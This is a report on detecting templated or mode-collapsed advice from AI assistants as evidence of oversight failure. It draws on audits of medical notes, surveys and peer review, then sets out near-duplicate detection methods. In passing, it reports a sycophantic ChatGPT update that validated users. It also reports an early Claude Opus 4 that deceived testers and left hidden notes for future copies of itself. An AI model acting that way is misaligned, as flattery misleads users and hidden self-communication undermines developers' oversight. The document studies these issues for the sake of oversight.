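# Detecting templated or mode-collapsed AI outputs as a signal of oversight failure

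## Uniform advice and why it might point to failed oversight

An AI assistant's output is uniform when its answers across many conversations are the same, or nearly the same, in wording, structure, substance or stance. Forensic auditors already treat unexplained sameness in medical notes, survey returns and referee reports as a reason to look closer. They could examine advice from assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in the same way, asking whether people with different needs get identical answers and whether this is a sign that oversight of the model has failed.

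Suppose two people tell the same assistant about their circumstances and ask how to invest their savings. One is 68 and retired, and owes a hospital more than a year's pension. The other is 25, with a secure salary and no debts. The assistant tells both to put four-fifths in stock funds and the rest in bonds, and to leave the money alone for at least ten years. This is ordinary advice for the 25-year-old, but the retiree may have to sell in a bad year to pay the hospital. A reviewer who saw only the text of the answer she received would find little to object to, because the same advice is sound for somebody else.

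The two people are invented, but using AI this way is fairly common. Kemp reported for the polling firm Gallup in August 2026, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. A human adviser who favours one plan can harm only his own clients. An opinion post, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, describes how a handful of models have taken over work once spread across many consultants. The post raises this as a concern but argues by analogy with a television series and offers very little evidence.

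### Where oversight acts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes how a company trains and releases an assistant. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text, and all later training is called post-training. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward signal. In practice, developers use several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

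Oversight means the human and automated checks on a model's training, changes and use. The reward signal is the earliest of these checks. If it scores a generic investment plan as highly as a tailored one, training doesn't encourage the model to tailor its advice.

Evaluation comes next, before launch. OpenAI listed test sets for skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety tests (some of which can block a launch) and trials with a small share of real users. Change control covers later edits, which can be as small as one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes one such line, which told the company's coding tool to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. The line passed several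 weeks of internal testing and shipped on April 16. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The company now plans to run a wide suite of tests on every system prompt edit.

Monitoring covers a model's use after release. On a Friday, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made its model flatter users, and by Sunday the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals.

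*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more narrowly, as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when a risk calls for it. Its framework has a real-time layer, where a radiologist might correct one AI-written report; a systemic layer, where developers watch behaviour across many tasks and may retrain the model; and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. The investment case belongs to the systemic layer, because someone reading answers one at a time could still spot that the plan was bad for the retiree, given her circumstances, but could not see that everybody was getting the same plan.

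### What is the same, and between whom

Uniform wording is the easiest kind of uniformity to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a surge of goblin metaphors to a reward signal that had unintentionally favoured them. Uniform structure is a recurring layout, such as a reassurance followed by some options and a warning. A template is a fixed frame of wording or structure that recurs across answers while some details change. Uniform substance means the same recommendation, however the model phrases it, and uniform stance means the same attitude towards the user or the question. The model in OpenAI's withdrawn update had a uniform stance because it tended to validate whatever users brought to it, including doubts and anger, even though the content of its answers varied.

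In the investment case, these kinds of uniformity can occur separately. Two answers could follow the same template but recommend quite different portfolios, which would harm nobody. They could also share no sentences and both recommend putting four-fifths of the money in stocks. Only the shared recommendation hurts the retiree, and a search for copied text would not find it.

What the auditor compares also matters. The largest body of evidence on repetition comes from sending one prompt many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. They then scored how similar in meaning the answers to the same request were. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The 1,250 answers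 to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. When a model concentrates like this on a few of the many acceptable answers it could give, it is called mode collapse.

In the same experiment, average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Overlap like this makes asking a second assistant less useful as a way to get an independent opinion.

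But those requests all used the same text and said nothing about the user, and a second river metaphor does no harm. Jiang and colleagues documented a tendency that could produce the two identical investment plans, but they did not test whether it does. To test that, an auditor has to compare users with a relevant difference, meaning one that ought to change the advice they receive. Debt and age are relevant to an investment plan, but a surname is not, so two clients who differ only in surname should get the same plan. Only sameness across users with a relevant difference bears directly on whether oversight has failed.

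### From sameness to a failed check

The inference runs in four steps:

1. These users needed different advice.
2. They received the same advice.
3. A working check would have caught this.
4. So a check failed.

An auditor can test step 2 empirically by collecting the answers and comparing them, once the kind of uniformity that counts and the threshold for similarity are settled.

Step 1 is only partly empirical. It is a fact that the retiree has debts, but whether they should change the plan is a judgement that needs a standard. Investment law has one. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) explains that suitable advice must reflect a client's age, income, time horizon and need for ready cash, as well as appetite for risk. Most subjects people ask an assistant about have no standard this definite.

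Some evidence suggests that the same text carries different risks for different people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models health and finance questions and had another AI model judge the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale. The judge rated each answer once with no knowledge of the user and once with a user profile written by a professional in the field. Without the profile, answers averaged 5, or "safe". With it, the same answers fell to 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and stayed at 5 or 6 for users of low vulnerability. The researchers did not formally validate the judge against human experts, and they trust the direction of the result more than its size.

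Under step 1, it is harder to establish what the assistant knew. The retiree in the example disclosed her debts, but real users often leave such details out. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either those users said they would mention or those professionals thought most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 real health conversations from a pool of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their ChatGPT histories. An AI judge scored each conversation twice, the second time with a profile built from what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that the judge rated safe without the profile were rated unsafe with it. Fitness advice changed most, from one of the safest-rated topics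 to one of the riskiest. The donors were paid volunteers and do not represent their countries. The judge compared each answer with one user's needs and did not compare answers given to different users, so the results support step 1 but leave step 2 open.

Step 3 is the weakest of the four. It is a claim about what would have happened, and it depends partly on which checks existed, what their designers meant them to catch, and what information the checks received. The health and finance studies both give reasons not to assume it. An oversight failure occurs when a check does not catch or correct something it was meant to. An evaluator given only the text of an answer will pass the retiree's plan while working as designed. If nobody had built a check that looks at the person as well as the answer, there is a gap in oversight, perhaps a blameworthy one, but no particular check has failed.

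OpenAI's flattering update doesn't fall clearly on either side of that line. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But its expert testers were responsible for noticing problems the metrics missed, and some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's decision-makers overruled this partial warning and launched the update because the trial users liked it.

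Step 4 also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that nobody had already caught the problem. A developer may have spotted the identical plans last week and be testing a fix. In that case oversight is working, but to an outside auditor who finds the plans today, it would look the same as if oversight had failed.

### Oversight failure without misalignment, and the reverse

A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Misalignment and oversight failure can each occur without the other.

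On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its coding tool to clear a model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued without a record of why it was doing what it was doing, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Several checks failed and repetition was among the symptoms, but the cause was the deleted reasoning, not a model pursuing something its developers had not intended.

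The 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 describes the reverse case, in which checks caught the misalignment. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Apollo Research, to test an early version of the model. In the test scenarios, that version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes worked against its developers' intentions, for example by leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic's own staff had seen much the same behaviour, attributed most of it to excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, and worked on that problem before release. It is less certain how fully they corrected the misalignment, because they did not have the final model's results on Apollo's tests and judged from similar scenarios that its behaviour was back in line with other models.

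Misalignment and failed oversight can also occur together. In OpenAI's flattering update, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped push the model towards pleasing people, which OpenAI did not intend and did not stop before launch. To call identical investment plans misaligned, someone would need to make a similar argument about what training had pushed the model towards. Even if an oversight failure were proven, the model might simply be falling back on a default plan.

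### Other explanations for the same pattern

Several ordinary causes can produce uniform answers. Some of them are compatible with a failed check, but none requires one.

- The same advice may be right for everyone, as when any doctor would send a patient with crushing chest pain to hospital.
- The assistant may never have received the fact that set the users apart.
- The developer, or a company that built its product on the model, may require standard text such as a disclaimer.
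- Post-training may have narrowed the model to a few favourite answers on every subject, investment included.
- The published advice from which models learn may itself be uniform.
- The operator may have chosen settings that remove most of the randomness from answers.
- The auditor may have created the sameness by putting every user's question in one standard form.
- The measure of similarity may be picking up a shared topic and vocabulary while the recommendations underneath differ.

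## What duplicated records have revealed in medicine, surveys and peer review

Auditors have searched medical notes, survey interviews and referees' reports on scientific papers for records that are too similar. They found repetition in all three fields, but working out what caused it was harder. Several ordinary causes they found in these fields might also explain uniform AI answers.

### Cloned notes in medicine

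Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays doctors partly according to how much a visit involved, and the doctor's note is the evidence. Private contractors process the claims and check the notes. *Medical Record Cloning*, by one of these contractors, Palmetto GBA, defines cloned documentation as text worded exactly like earlier entries, usually because the doctor used a template or carried old text forward. Palmetto accepts both methods, but it does not expect a patient to have exactly the same problem, symptoms and treatment at every visit. When the notes imply this, it refuses payment or claims the money back.

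Palmetto is mainly describing repetition within one patient's record. Notes can also match across patients, as when a doctor records the same symptoms and examination for everyone seen that week. AAPC, which trains medical billing coders, reports that insurers and Medicare contractors warn against this too, because different patients are unlikely to have had identical signs, symptoms and services. According to DecisionHealth's *Contractor medical director* (2026), doctors at a session with the contractors' medical directors heard that recording the same visit length for every patient can also raise suspicion in an audit.

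A medical note that matches the same patient's last note is like an AI assistant giving one user the same advice twice, which may be right if nothing has changed. Two patients with the same note are like the retiree and the 25-year-old who received the same investment plan.

Medicare contractors have found copying hard to detect. *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) reports the answers to a questionnaire that the inspector general of the US health department sent to 18 of them in January 2013. Nine said they could identify copied language in electronic records, and fifteen said they could identify overdocumentation, which means padding a note with false or irrelevant detail to justify a higher bill. The inspector general explained that padding is visible in a single claim, whereas a reviewer may have to compare several claims from one patient or provider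 to notice copying. Only three contractors used audit logs, which show who changed a record and when. Twiddy (2014) reported that by early 2014 contractors were seeing more claims for different services with identical documentation, and that the inspector general had made this a target for the year.

Some of the cloning did hide overbilling. *Avoid documentation cloning* (2019) reports that investigators at the insurer AmeriHealth found providers charging for more complex visits based on cloned notes instead of the service they had given.

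But repetition is also a normal part of record-keeping. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all the electronic notes on adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020, more than 104 million notes on nearly 2 million people. A program slid a ten-word window through each note, one word at a time, and marked all ten words as duplicates if the same sequence had already appeared in that patient's record. By this count, 50.1% of about 33 billion words repeated earlier text. In the common types of note tracked over time, the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

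Clinicians copied slightly more than half of the duplicated text from their own earlier notes and the rest from other clinicians' notes. Steinkamp and colleagues blame the design of the records. Each visit and each clinician needs a separate document, so a lasting fact, such as an old operation, gets buried in earlier notes unless someone copies it into the newest one. The differences between note types fit this explanation. Daily progress notes, which have to be comprehensive, contained a lot of duplicated text, while notes of telephone calls or operations contained less. The researchers call the copying a rational response to a poor system, but they inferred the motive from the text and did not ask the clinicians.

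Copying text in medical records does harm even when it isn't fraud. A copied mistake can spread through a record until nobody can correct every instance, and copying can make the record so long that a busy doctor may not read it. An auditor looking only for fraud would dismiss the duplicated text as a false alarm, even though it could harm patients.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) found a similar level of repetition at Oregon Health & Science University. In 2018 the median follow-up note shared 58.8% of its words, in the same order, with the same author's previous note on that patient, up from 47.9% in 2009. The hospital's software also tracked the source of the text, and in 2018 55.9% came from templates, 14.7% was copied and 29.4% was typed by clinicians.

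Both teams compared each note only with earlier notes on the same patient. The 50.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how often two patients have the same note, which is closer to what an auditor of AI advice would want to know. The large share of templated text suggests that overlap across patients is also common, because a template puts the same standard text into many patients' notes. Templates can save time and make notes more consistent, but as Rule and colleagues point out, they can also insert default examination findings that the clinician never observed.

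Repetition is so routine that a ban would be unworkable, and Medicare does not have one. CMS, the agency that runs the programme, sets out its instructions to contractors in *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024). It permits templates but discourages those that offer only tick-boxes or little room to write, because they often leave out the detail needed to justify payment. Contractors may use software to pick out suspicious claims, but they must not deny a claim simply because it fails one screening criterion. When their data suggest a problem with a particular provider, they first examine a "probe" sample, generally of 20 to 40 claims, to check whether the suspected error is real. Palmetto's policy of refusing payment for cloned notes is consistent with these instructions only if a reviewer reads the record and concludes that it is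 cloned, rather than relying on a software match alone.

AI scribes now draft many of the notes too. They record the conversation between doctor and patient and write a summary for the doctor to check. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. GAO does not mention cloning, and its main worry about the notes is accuracy. There are few independent studies of these tools, and some may not keep the recording, which makes it harder to compare the note with what the patient and doctor said.

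UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!*, compliance guidance from a university health centre in Texas, lists identical language across encounters as one of five red flags for auditors of AI-drafted notes. It also advises auditors to check whether doctors are signing the drafts without changing them. The second check bears more directly on oversight, since the doctor's review is supposed to catch a draft that does not fit the patient.

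*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) notes that the AI software, unlike a template, writes free text from the conversation, so its drafts should vary more. In their commentary *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, Togunwa and Platt (2026) suggest that the AI's errors may still be more uniform from visit to visit than a doctor's, and harder to notice. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

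### Near-identical answers in surveys

International survey organisations hire local firms, which hire interviewers, and someone in that chain may copy a completed questionnaire to save time or money. These organisations routinely remove exact duplicates, but a forger who changes a few answers in each copy gets past that check.

In 2015, survey researchers Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins proposed a test for near-duplicates, which are pairs of records that overlap by more than a chosen threshold without being identical. For each respondent, their program finds the other respondent whose answers match most often and records the percentage of questions on which they match. If Anna matches Ben on 75% of the questions and Carlos on 25%, her score is 75%. A respondent who scored above 85% counted as a high match. If more than 5% of a survey's respondents were high matches, they considered the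 survey likely to contain falsified data.

They based the 85% threshold on simulations. They generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, apparently with both answers equally likely. The average score was 66%, and nobody scored above 85%. When they made the answers correlated, as they are in real surveys, scores rose on average but again stayed below the threshold. They also tried the test on decades of data from two respected American surveys, where only 35 people, fewer than 0.05% of respondents, were high matches. They then ran it on more than 1,000 public datasets from international surveys, and nearly one in five failed.

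The Pew Research Center, which had a stake in the matter because it runs international surveys, published a rebuttal. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) argued that Kuriakose and Robbins had used the wrong baseline for how similar responses should be when nothing is wrong. Real surveys ask many questions on which most people agree, which makes genuine responses much more similar.

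Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions and opinion on each is evenly split. Two strangers agree on any one question half the time, so they will match on about 50, and a match on 86 is almost impossible. Suppose instead that 90% of people give the same answer to every question. The chance that two strangers agree on a question is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so they will match on about 82. A match on more than 85 is not unusual, and each respondent in a survey of 1,000 people has 999 others who might match that closely.

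Simmons and colleagues found a related mistake in the reasoning of Kuriakose and Robbins, who had noted that two people with a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will agree on all 100 less than 1% of the time. This is correct, but the same two people will agree on at least 85 questions more than 99% of the time.

The Pew team then ran its own simulations under different conditions. With evenly split questions, they found no high matches in any survey of 100 questions or more. With only 20 questions, the median survey had 10% high matches among 500 respondents and 40% among 2,500, because a larger sample gives each respondent more people to match. When the split varied at random from question to question, the median among 1,000 respondents was 91% high matches with 20 questions and 15% with 60. The number of answer options also mattered. When the team drew questions with two to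 four options from a real American election study, the median share of high matches was 25% even with 80 questions, compared with none in the evenly split simulation of the same size.

Simmons and colleagues also ran the test on Pew's own US telephone surveys. There was little reason to suspect forgery in these surveys, because interviewers were monitored live and contact records were detailed. In four political surveys, between 12% and 39% of respondents were high matches, above the 5% limit. The highest figure came from by far the largest survey, with 10,000 respondents. But sample size and survey length did not fully explain the matches. A July 2015 survey of 2,002 people with 52 questions had 13% high matches, whereas the median was zero both in the evenly split simulations and in those drawn from the election study under the same conditions. They attribute the gap to what the survey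 asked about and when.

The team also analysed a survey of religion in which 35,071 Americans answered the same 41 questions. In random samples of about 1,000 people, no more than 6% were high matches. Within individual religious groups, the figure was 39% among Mormons, 33% among atheists and 31% among Southern Baptists, but only 1% among Jews. Each of the first three groups tends to be more uniform in belief and practice than other American religious groups. An auditor who judged interviews from a mostly Mormon town by a national baseline could therefore mistake real answers for fabricated ones.

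Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016). He agreed that 85% was "not a magic number" and said that he and Kuriakose had never recommended the test for every survey. He wrote that a flag was a sign of possible fabrication and that further investigation might find none, as Pew had shown for its survey of religion. He also reported that the test had led one international project to discover that it had published the wrong data file, and the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, to find a small set of fabricated interviews in one country. Other researchers, he said, reported that the test flagged surveys that more expensive checks had already led them to doubt.

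The test finds real faults, but it also flags a lot of honest data. Neither Robbins nor the Pew team reported what share of the flagged international surveys contained forged interviews. Without that number, "one in five" is only the share of surveys that deserve a second look, not a rate of fraud. Outsiders could not easily check the flagged surveys, because Kuriakose and Robbins withheld the surveys' names after their editors warned of legal trouble.

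Simmons and colleagues recommend that researchers settle such cases with evidence other than the answers themselves. Interviewers increasingly use tablets or similar devices, which can time each section of an interview and record sound at random moments. The local firm may also know of a harmless reason for an odd pattern.

### Copied referee reports

Journals ask experts, called referees, to assess submitted papers independently. Day (2022), in *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*, looked for different referees who had submitted the same text. Day worked for the publisher SAGE and used its records from 19 journals, which held 218,204 comments on 66,815 articles from 62,794 referee accounts. He excluded four other journals that gave referees template questions, because referees often pasted the questions into their reports. He also left out very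 short comments, later rounds of review and comments that recommended rejection.

Day ran six searches, from exact matching of whole comments to looser matching of sentences and fragments. In one, he looked for repeated sentences that contained a mistake. Two referees may both write "This is an interesting paper", but they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same sentence by chance.

The searches uncovered a large cluster of accounts that had submitted several of the same comments. When Day checked the publisher's records, he found that editors had rejected some of the manuscripts these accounts reviewed because the editors suspected the involvement of a paper mill, a business that writes fake research papers and sells authorship of them. He assumed that a paper mill also controlled the accounts, which would let it influence the reviews. This was unproven but reasonable, because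 a large group of referees is very unlikely to write the same reports repeatedly by chance, even if two referees might occasionally write the same short one.

Day counted 357 accounts that had produced full or partial duplicates, 47 accounts in the paper-mill cluster, and 29 accounts that he removed because their duplication was innocent. He does not state how these groups overlap. The 47 should be among the 357, because they were part of the network of duplicating accounts. The 29 probably are not, because Day reran the searches after removing false positives. On this reading, about 0.6% of all accounts had duplicated text, and about 13% of those belonged to the suspected paper mill. That leaves 310 duplicating accounts outside the cluster, or 281 if the 357 include the 29 innocent ones.

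Those remaining accounts have no settled explanation. Day thought some looked like fraud by individuals or smaller groups. Others may be noise, since one of the looser searches returned many isolated pairs. The 13% figure should not be read as the share of duplicating accounts that were fraudulent, because Day did not investigate every case and his totals change with the search settings.

The innocent cases he did identify had mundane explanations. Editorial board members shared template comments or quoted from referees' reports, staff made practice documents for training, and some referees with two accounts used their own template in both. Among duplicated single sentences, harmless repetition was much more common than misconduct, because referees repeated stock phrases, the titles of special collections and references they wanted authors to cite.

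Day got stronger evidence by checking who had recommended the referees. Some journals let authors recommend referees, and an author who recommended an account that submitted a copied report comes under suspicion. The 47 accounts had reviewed 77 articles, and by tracing who had recommended them, Day could identify further submissions that probably came from the paper mill. A simple search for copied text had led investigators to a much wider fraud. Day acknowledges that fraudsters can easily evade the method by making every report unique.

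### What carries over to AI answers

Like the Medicare contractors, an auditor of AI advice needs to see many cases side by side, and also needs a baseline that suits the assistant's users. If most people who ask an assistant about investing are young, employed and free of debt, most of them should get similar plans, and a high match rate is no more suspicious than it was among the Mormons.

The other conditions that Pew varied also have rough equivalents in AI outputs. Short answers have fewer points on which to differ, like a survey with few questions. A question with only two or three sensible answers will produce matches by default, like a survey with few options. The number of conversations matters most if the auditor scores each answer by its closest match, as Kuriakose and Robbins scored respondents. In a collection of a million conversations, almost any answer to a common question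 will have a close match, so a threshold that works for a thousand conversations will flag far too many answers.

The largest difference is authorship. Duplicate interviews and referee reports were suspicious because they were supposed to come from different people, and the match suggested that one person or organisation had produced them all. An AI assistant's answers are already known to come from one model. If two answers contain the same peculiar mistake, the auditor learns that the model made it twice. The mistake may still be serious, but Day's reason for treating it as a clue to fraud does not apply.

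Medicine is the better comparison. When one doctor's notes match across patients, usually no one disputes who wrote them, and the auditor wants to know whether each note describes its patient. An auditor would ask the same about the retiree's investment plan. The large studies of medical notes did not measure repetition across patients, so they provide no ready-made baseline for it.

Repetition by a model also reveals less about conduct than repetition by people. When a clinician pastes an old note or a paper mill reuses a report, an investigator can ask about that decision. A model can produce the same advice a thousand times without anyone deciding to copy it. It can also phrase the advice differently each time, which would have defeated Day's searches even though nobody meant to hide anything.

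In all three fields, investigators needed evidence from outside the matching text, such as audit logs, interview timings or the name of the person who recommended a referee. For an AI assistant, the developer holds much of the equivalent evidence, including the system prompt, the history of changes and the results of internal tests. But unlike someone checking medical notes, who can't repeat a patient's visit with one symptom changed, an outside auditor with access to the assistant can ask for the investment plan again and leave out the hospital debt.

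## Collecting answers and finding copied or templated text

An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant gives everyone the same investment plan needs many of its answers. These answers can come from the provider's logs, from users who share their conversations, or from questions the auditor sends while posing as different made-up users. Each source over-represents some people and some questions, and no method of matching text can correct for that.

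### Where the answers come from

Only the company that runs an assistant has the full record of its conversations, and privacy limits what its staff may read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe *Clio*, a system Anthropic uses to study its logs without having people read them. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes any summary that still reveals private details. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

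Anthropic could use Clio to group conversations by what the assistant recommended, and then see whether retirees and 25-year-olds end up in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues mostly grouped conversations by what users wanted, so their results don't show whether this happens. If the assistant gave a ruinous plan to only a handful of retirees, Clio's minimum group size would hide those conversations. The published results also leave out business customers, and Clio does not support comparisons by location. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the size limit and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, but outsiders have no such access. Publishing the summaries may not be safe either, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from them.

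Outsiders can study conversations that users have agreed to share. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who let them record and publish the conversations. They released 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, about three-quarters of them with GPT-3.5. The records give a user's country and state but not age, income or debts, so an auditor learns these only if the user mentions them. The chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and Zhao and colleagues expect that most users had some connection with the IT industry. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration.

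*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations with Bing Copilot logs that Microsoft cannot make public. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among the least active users, business and finance made up 9.2% of Copilot conversations but 6.4% of WildChat's, and health made up 6.5% of Copilot's but 4.7% of WildChat's. An auditor studying advice would therefore find proportionally less of it in WildChat than in ordinary use.

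Some researchers ask people to donate their whole chat history instead. European users can demand theirs under data protection law, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) explains, and ChatGPT has an export button. The health conversations in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* came from a larger collection of 202,590 conversations that users had exported and donated. A full history can show that the retiree mentioned her hospital debt in March and asked about investing in June. But the donated collection spans several generations of ChatGPT, from December 2022 to February 2026, so an auditor would have to compare answers from the same model version before attributing a pattern to that version.

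Most people will not hand over their chat history, even for money. Of 2,884 experienced survey-takers in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 finished the study and donated. Those who do donate may not be typical users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 participants who donated their conversations from the chatbot service Character.AI had disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot than participants who did not donate. If the same is true of people who seek advice, donated histories contain more personal facts than most, which gave the assistant a better chance to tailor its answers. Donors can also leave conversations out (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026).

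Donated transcripts may also lack the chatbot's settings. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 donated transcripts from the companion services Replika and Character.AI. These transcripts did not record how users or platforms had configured each chatbot, so two matching answers could come from one set of instructions that the auditor can't see. The paper also used 386 transcripts from a controlled study, in which 110 participants talked weekly to a chatbot with a known model and a minimal system prompt.

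Anyone with access to an assistant can also invent users and ask questions on their behalf. Kayser-Bril (2025) collected about 300 lists of historical dates from OpenAI, xAI and Google models for *Are all LLMs the same?*, published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. The auditor chooses the model, the test date and the exact wording, and can repeat the question as often as the budget allows. But invented questions may not resemble the ones people ask. Real questions in WildChat are often ambiguous, change subject halfway or switch languages, and about 41% of the conversations have more than one exchange. A single, clear question about investing may get a standard answer that a longer conversation would have changed. An auditor can reduce this risk by basing the invented questions on donated ones. Client profiles that differ in a single fact are discussed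 later, with tests of whether advice changes with the person.

### Removing text that is meant to repeat

Before comparing answers, the auditor should set aside repeated requests or count each one once, because similar answers to the same request are weak evidence of how the assistant treats different people. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the larger WildChat release consisted of conversations whose first 500 characters appeared in roughly 100 or more others. The most common openings mostly came from bursts of automated use. The largest group, about 200,000 conversations, began with instructions for a chatbot named Zexy in a gaming group.

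Answers also contain text that should match. An assistant may quote the user's question before answering it, and a law or company policy may require the same risk warning under every investment plan. If two 50-word answers have no words in common, their overlap in three-word sequences is zero. Adding the same 200-word warning to both gives them 198 shared sequences out of 298 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.66, even though the advice hasn't changed.

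Standard text caused this problem for search engines. Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, tested two matching methods on 1.6 billion pages and had a person check samples of the matches. The method based on word sequences was correct for 86% of matched pairs from different websites, but for only 34% of pairs from the same website. Pages on one site often share a lot of standard text and differ only in the main item, such as the product for sale. Many of the errors came from two databases, one of genetic sequences and one of local history, whose pages shared hundreds or thousands of words and differed in a run of 10 to 30. An assistant's answers are more like pages from one site, and the few words that differ may be the recommendation.

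*Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near Duplicate Detection* found that isolating a web page's main content first helped find more of the true near-duplicates. Doing this for AI answers takes more than one rule. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), AI models wrote more than a million poems, and 38.65% of them needed cleaning even though the instructions asked for only the poem. The models added titles, introductions, notes on the rhyme scheme and closing remarks.

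The auditor should keep any text removed during cleaning. Matthews and Hamilton removed the titles from the poems and then found that the titles were repetitive too. Eleven models gave a total of 1,219 poems the title "The Weight of Light". In an audit of advice, the auditor would want to know if a model gave a warning instead of advice, but a cleaning program would delete the warning.

### Finding near-duplicates

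Comparing every answer with every other soon becomes impractical. A million answers make about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than five days to check at a million comparisons a second. Ten million answers would take more than a year. *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, covers a faster three-stage method that search engines and AI developers use to remove copies of web pages (Leskovec, 2025).

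The program first breaks each answer into overlapping sequences of words or characters, known as shingles. With three-word shingles, "leave the money there" becomes "leave the money" and "the money there". Changing one word affects only the few shingles that contain it, so a lightly edited copy keeps most of the original's shingles.

The similarity of two answers is then the number of different shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either. For sets of shingles A and B, this is the Jaccard overlap:

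J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap runs from 0 for no shared shingles to 1 for identical sets. If two answers contain eight distinct shingles in total and share three of them, their overlap is 3/8, or 0.375.

The second stage, MinHash, replaces each answer's long set of shingles with a short list of numbers. In effect, each number records which of the answer's shingles comes first when all the shingles in the collection are randomly shuffled. Under the same shuffle, two answers get the same number exactly when the first shingle that appears in either answer appears in both. Every shingle in the two answers is equally likely to come first, so the chance of a match equals the share of their combined shingles that they have in common, which is the Jaccard overlap.

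One shuffle gives only a match or a mismatch, so the program repeats the process, say 100 times, and stores the 100 results as the answer's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the overlap. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which used the method to clean a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error of this estimate as √(J(1 − J)/k), where J is the overlap and k is the number of shuffles. At an overlap of 0.5, 100 shuffles give a standard error of 0.05. In practice, programs replace each shuffle with a hash function, which turns each shingle into an arbitrary number, and keep the smallest number.

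The third stage avoids comparing all the signatures. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, or rows, and puts answers with an identical band into the same bucket. Only answers that share a bucket at least once become candidates for a proper comparison. If two answers have overlap s, the chance that they agree on one number is s, and the chance that they agree on a whole band is s^r. They therefore differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and in all the bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the program catches the pair is what remains:

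1 − (1 − s^r)^b

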